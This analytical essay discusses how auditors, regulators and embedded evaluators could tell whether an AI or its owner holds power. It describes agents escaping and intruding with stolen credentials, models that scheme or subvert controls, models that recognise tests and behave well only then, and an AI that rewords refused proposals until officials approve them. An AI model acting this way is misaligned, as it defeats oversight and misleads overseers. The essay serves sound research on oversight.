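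The two sides would probably learn different things from the same incident. Another break-in at a company with poor security would fit Kapoor and Narayanan's view. They would have more trouble explaining agents that escaped from a company that had properly installed the known controls, or that did great harm before anyone had caught them doing something less harmful. Archer and Suhendra would presumably want to see a model abandon the plan it was given because events had shown that the plan made no sense, and then act on a plan of its own. People who see the incidents as failures of alignment expect agents to get better at covert reasoning and do more damage as they become more capable. They should become less worried if much more capable agents misbehaved no more often, including when the agents had reason to think nobody was watching.

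Evidence for AI-held power that builds up over years would have to show an AI pursuing the same unauthorised end across many separate jobs for weeks or months, and doing those jobs somewhat worse as a result. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted less than a week and served a single test.

### What each mistake would cost

People could go wrong by blaming the owner for an AI's power, or by blaming an AI for its owner's.

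| | They blame the owner, but the AI is the threat | They blame the AI, but a person is the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Likely response | Sanction the company or replace its directors | Retrain or replace the AI and leave the management alone |
| Who keeps the power | The AI, under new directors who know it less well | The person, who may be in charge of the retraining |
| Who suffers unfairly | Directors who would have helped if somebody had warned them | Customers who lose a useful system |
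| When it becomes too late | When nobody can switch the AI off | When nobody is left who could refuse the person's orders |

Officials can calculate how sure they should be before they act against the AI instead of the people. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is the real threat, *A* the harm the AI does if officials wrongly act against the people, and *H* the harm the overlooked person does if officials wrongly act against the AI. Acting against the AI is better if *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, if *p* is greater than *H*/(*A* + *H*).

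If overlooking a dangerous AI and overlooking a dangerous owner are equally bad mistakes, blaming the owner is the better choice as long as the probability that the AI is the danger is below 50 percent. If overlooking the AI is three times as bad, that threshold falls to 25 percent. If a human takeover would be worse, as Davidson thinks it might be, the threshold rises above 50 percent. The calculation assumes that only one of the two is dangerous, which would be false if a power-hungry executive were relying on an AI that was deceiving him.

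Officials may be able to act against both the AI and the people deploying it. Suppose they see a 30 percent chance that the threat comes from the AI rather than the people, and that acting against the wrong one would mean a loss of 100. Acting only against the people then has an expected loss of 30, and acting only against the AI has an expected loss of 70. A measure that dealt with both threats would be worth taking if it meant a loss of less than 30. If the chance were 5 percent, the loss would have to be less than 5. Such measures are therefore worth the most when officials are least sure whom to blame.

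Several of Forethought's recommendations would help whether the threat comes from the human owner or the AI. Armed forces could buy AI from more than one developer, so that no single model controlled most of their weapons. Autonomous weapons could have a remote off switch that works even if the AI's training has gone wrong. AI companies could require several people to approve access to unrestricted models, even for chief executives. The AI Futures Project thinks that stopping insiders from making an AI loyal to themselves would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment, so some of these measures should be worth taking even for people who think the AI is the greater danger.

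Other measures reduce one danger but increase the other. Having several companies at the frontier makes a coup harder, because each company's AI can help check the others'. But Forethought acknowledges that a single project might ease the race between developers and make it harder for an AI to escape by copying itself.

The hardest conflict is over obedience. Forethought wants military AI to refuse illegal orders, even when a leader insists they are legal. An AI that does this reliably is a safeguard against a coup, but it can also overrule its commander. An AI that always obeyed would be no threat to its commander, but everyone else would have to trust the commander not to misuse it.

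## How to find out whose power is growing

In the divergence test, investigators consider who would prevail if an AI and its owner wanted different things. They can't observe this while the two seem to agree, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

### Signs inside the organisation

The most direct sign is whether the owner can reverse what its AI has done. An internal auditor at the drug company could pick 20 of the AI's decisions at random, ask the directors to undo them, and record how long it takes. A regulator might have the power to order the same exercise, but a competitor or a foreign government would not. People would have to reverse the decisions without the AI's help, because otherwise the exercise would show only that the AI was willing to cooperate that day. The auditor would also need to compare the results with what human managers would have done, since a company that can't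 get out of a five-year lease has lost nothing to its AI if a human manager would have signed the same lease.

Counting how often people overrule the AI is easier, since a company can log every approval and refusal. But the count is hard to interpret, because directors who approve everything may still be in control. In another company, managers might send back a third of the AI's proposals over wording and never question its budget.

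A company can switch off its AI for a week to find out how long it could operate without the AI, and regulators could require this. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers that their critical functions depend on. A bank could still meet the EU requirement by planning to move to a second supplier that uses the same model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes a similar estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would drop from 2 times its old pace to about 1.2 times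 without AI, losing 40 percent of its current speed. These figures are rough, since the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

Even a precise figure for how much Anthropic's researchers depend on Claude would not show whether they had lost control, because they could rely on it for most of their work and still decide what it worked on.

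Auditors could also ask whether anyone can explain why the AI made a particular decision. But people are good at inventing reasons afterwards, and an AI can supply a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Predictions are harder to fake. The auditor could change a few facts in an old case, ask the responsible manager what the AI would now recommend, and then run the AI on the changed case. A manager who usually predicts correctly understands the system fairly well, though failing the test doesn't necessarily mean the AI is hiding anything. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that when the parts of a complex system are tightly linked, people may struggle even to understand its errors.

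Finally, money, computing power or passwords might move in ways that no human ordered. Accountants can compare payments with the approvals behind them. Banks and cloud companies also record what an AI's owner spent and which machines it used, so an investigator needn't rely only on the owner's books. But people delegate work to an AI so that they don't have to order each step, so the investigator has to establish whether a payment falls within something that somebody authorised. Many companies may not have written that down clearly. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

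This check would also work best against a clumsy AI. The drug company's directors signed everything their AI drafted, so an auditor would find a human order behind every payment.

### A ministry that accepts 99 percent

Suppose a ministry uses an AI to recommend which businesses should receive grants, and accepts 9,900 of its 10,000 recommendations each year. Perhaps the AI gives good advice and the officials catch its few mistakes. Perhaps they stopped reading the files long ago and refuse one in a hundred for appearances. They might also read carefully but be unable to enforce a refusal.

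Auditors could start by planting 20 bad recommendations, for businesses that plainly don't qualify, and withdrawing them before the ministry pays anyone. Officials who read the files might catch 17. Officials who refuse 1 percent at random would have an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of catching none. Auditors can therefore use a small test to distinguish two groups of officials with the same acceptance rate.

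The auditors could then check what happened to the 100 proposals that officials really refused. If the AI reworded 90 of them and the officials later approved those, the ministry has refused only 10 of the original 10,000, and its true acceptance rate is 99.9 percent.

The invented results below show how three ministries with the same acceptance rate could differ.

| | Officials check, and refusals last | Officials have stopped checking | Officials check, but refusals don't last |
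|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Refusals still in force after six months, out of 100 | 95 | 95 | 10 |
| Work done in a week without the AI | 60% of normal | 40% of normal | 5% of normal |

The ministry in the middle column has given up real authority but could probably take it back by reading the files again. In the last column, the officials know what is going on but can't do much about it, so the AI holds much of the ministry's power over grants. The ministry would have lost this control even if the AI's advice were excellent, and the quality of the advice would be one reason nobody had complained.

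To judge the advice itself, the ministry could give 500 of the original applications to outside experts who hadn't seen the AI's recommendations. If they disagreed with the AI on 40, that would be weak evidence of a problem, since two experts might disagree with each other about as often. The evidence would be much stronger if 35 of the 40 involved businesses that the AI favoured and that all bought from the same supplier. Even then, the auditors wouldn't know whether the AI had developed this preference in training or somebody had planted it.

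The experts need the original applications because the AI may have written the summaries that officials read. An official who spots a planted mistake in a summary could easily miss a fact that the AI had left out. Planted errors are also cruder than anything a capable AI would try, so catching 17 out of 20 shows that officials are paying attention, but not that they could detect a carefully biased recommendation.

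### Incident reports and agent identifiers

A ministry can run these tests on itself, but outsiders mostly depend on arrangements that governments and AI companies set up for other reasons. These arrangements are better for identifying who owns an AI than for showing whether the AI did what its owner wanted.

| | Identifies the owner? | Shows whether the AI acted on the owner's wishes? |
|---|---|---|
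| Incident reports | Yes, but mainly to the state | Sometimes, in the developer's own account |
| Agent identifiers | Yes, if the agent uses its own | No |
| Credentials that record a delegated task | Yes | Only whether the agent kept to its permissions |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | The owner is already known | Potentially, for the developer's wishes |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents.

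The Californian law requires developers to report one kind of incident that comes close to the divergence test. They must report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They must also report a loss of control that causes death or injury. These reports can show that an AI acted against its developer's wishes, but the developer writes the report and needs to provide only a short description of the incident.

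These laws would miss most of what happens at the drug company. The company uses a model but doesn't develop one, and an AI that wins it better contracts every month causes no incident. The deadlines also start only once a developer knows what has happened. In the Medicare case, up to eight weeks passed before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done, and a 72-hour rule wouldn't have shortened that. Foreign governments won't learn much either, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries.

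Proposals for identifying AI agents address a different problem. Someone dealing with an agent may not know whose it is. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest giving each running copy of an AI an identifier, much as every aircraft has a registration. An investigator could then find out whom to question after an incident, or whom to ask to shut the system down.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) goes a step further and proposes that an agent carry credentials showing which person delegated a task to it and what it is allowed to do. A supplier could check that the drug company's AI had permission to sign a contract worth up to $1 million. An investigator who later found a $5 million contract would know that the AI had exceeded its permissions. But the check would not catch ten bad contracts for $900,000 each, because each one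 is within the limit.

An AI agent's identifier doesn't show whether the agent followed its deployer's instructions, just as an aircraft's registration doesn't show whether the pilot followed the owner's. Identifiers could even make misattribution more likely, because observers who are certain which company an agent belongs to may feel equally certain that the company wanted what the agent did. Stolen credentials, like those the agents used at Hugging Face, could also lead observers to the wrong company.

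### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to work mainly from what a company chose to send them. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used drafts of Anthropic's report and some other non-public evidence to assess the company's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning.

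In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto the reports, though it can require redactions in certain categories.

Working inside a company lets evaluators compare what it publishes with what it believes. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk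 Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, looks for signs that AI systems are scheming against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, or the controls on them. They will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether any have happened while OpenAI was using the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

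This assessment comes closest to testing whether an AI acts on its owner's wishes. The other assessments at OpenAI include METR's search for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

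According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme breaks the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators. Under one restriction he quotes, Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say that it declined.

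All these evaluators study companies that develop AI. They might discover that a model is inclined to work against its owner, which would be useful to every customer. But they wouldn't see that one customer's cash now passes through systems only the AI can operate.

### Believing "our AI acted alone"

If an AI attacked another country's computers, its owner might say the AI had acted alone, whether or not the owner had ordered the attack.

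Suppose the victim initially sees a 30 percent chance that the AI acted alone. It expects 95 percent of innocent owners and 90 percent of guilty ones to claim that the AI did, so hearing this claim should raise its estimate only to 31 percent. Now suppose that 60 percent of innocent owners would open their records to inspectors, but only 5 percent of guilty ones would. Opening them would raise the estimate from 30 to 84 percent. Refusing would lower it to 15 percent, which would be unfair to an innocent government that refused only to protect military secrets.

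The victim can't easily collect this evidence alone. According to Smith and colleagues, the RAND participants who wanted faster attribution recognised that the US government could directly observe little of a rogue AI's behaviour. The government would need information from the owners or operators of the affected networks, and perhaps help from AI companies to interpret it.

Records are more convincing if their owner couldn't have rewritten them after the attack. A company could publish a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs, which would no longer match if anyone changed the logs. After an incident, a rival could check the logs against the fingerprints. The company might still have left something out from the start, so investigators would also want to compare its logs with the victim's, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did with their stolen credentials.

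Inspectors could also give the same model the same instructions in a sealed copy of the original setting. If it attacked in 30 out of 100 attempts, they would know that it didn't need an order, though someone might still have given one. To find out, they would have to interview staff and check who had been able to change the AI's instructions. Inspectors who had been working on site before the attack would have a great advantage.

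The existing evaluators might not satisfy a foreign rival. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, and said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. Such redactions are meant to keep information from rivals, including the government that would need convincing. METR could say how much was missing, but a Chinese official would still have to trust an American nonprofit's conclusions about an American company.

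Evaluators' financial interests could raise further doubts. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, also makes money by helping companies and governments deploy AI.

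Two rival governments could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on inspectors before anything went wrong. Each might nominate some of the inspectors, who would see everything but answer only a few agreed questions, such as what instructions the AI had and when its owner learned of the attack. The rival would get its answers without seeing the model's design. Both governments would have to let inspectors into places they would rather keep secret, so they might agree to this for commercial AI companies but refuse it for their armed forces.

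### When the model recognises the test

Even inspectors with full access have trouble interpreting an AI's good behaviour, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason that testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models behave differently when they detect evaluation or oversight. It also found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions, or even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

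Suppose a misaligned model would misbehave in 5 percent of tests if it mistook them for real work. Its chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving would be only 0.6 percent (0.95¹⁰⁰), so a perfect record would be strong evidence that the model was not misaligned in this way. If the model instead had a 90 percent chance of recognising each test, and behaved well whenever it did, its chance of a perfect record would rise to 61 percent, and such a record would give inspectors very little evidence.

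Records of what a model did during real work are more informative, though a model may also behave better there if it thinks somebody is watching. Some of the ministry's tests avoid this problem because they test the officials. In one, officials look for a planted error themselves, and in another they work for a week with the AI switched off. The AI can't change the results of either test by behaving well during an inspection. The week without it would also show whether it had already made itself indispensable.
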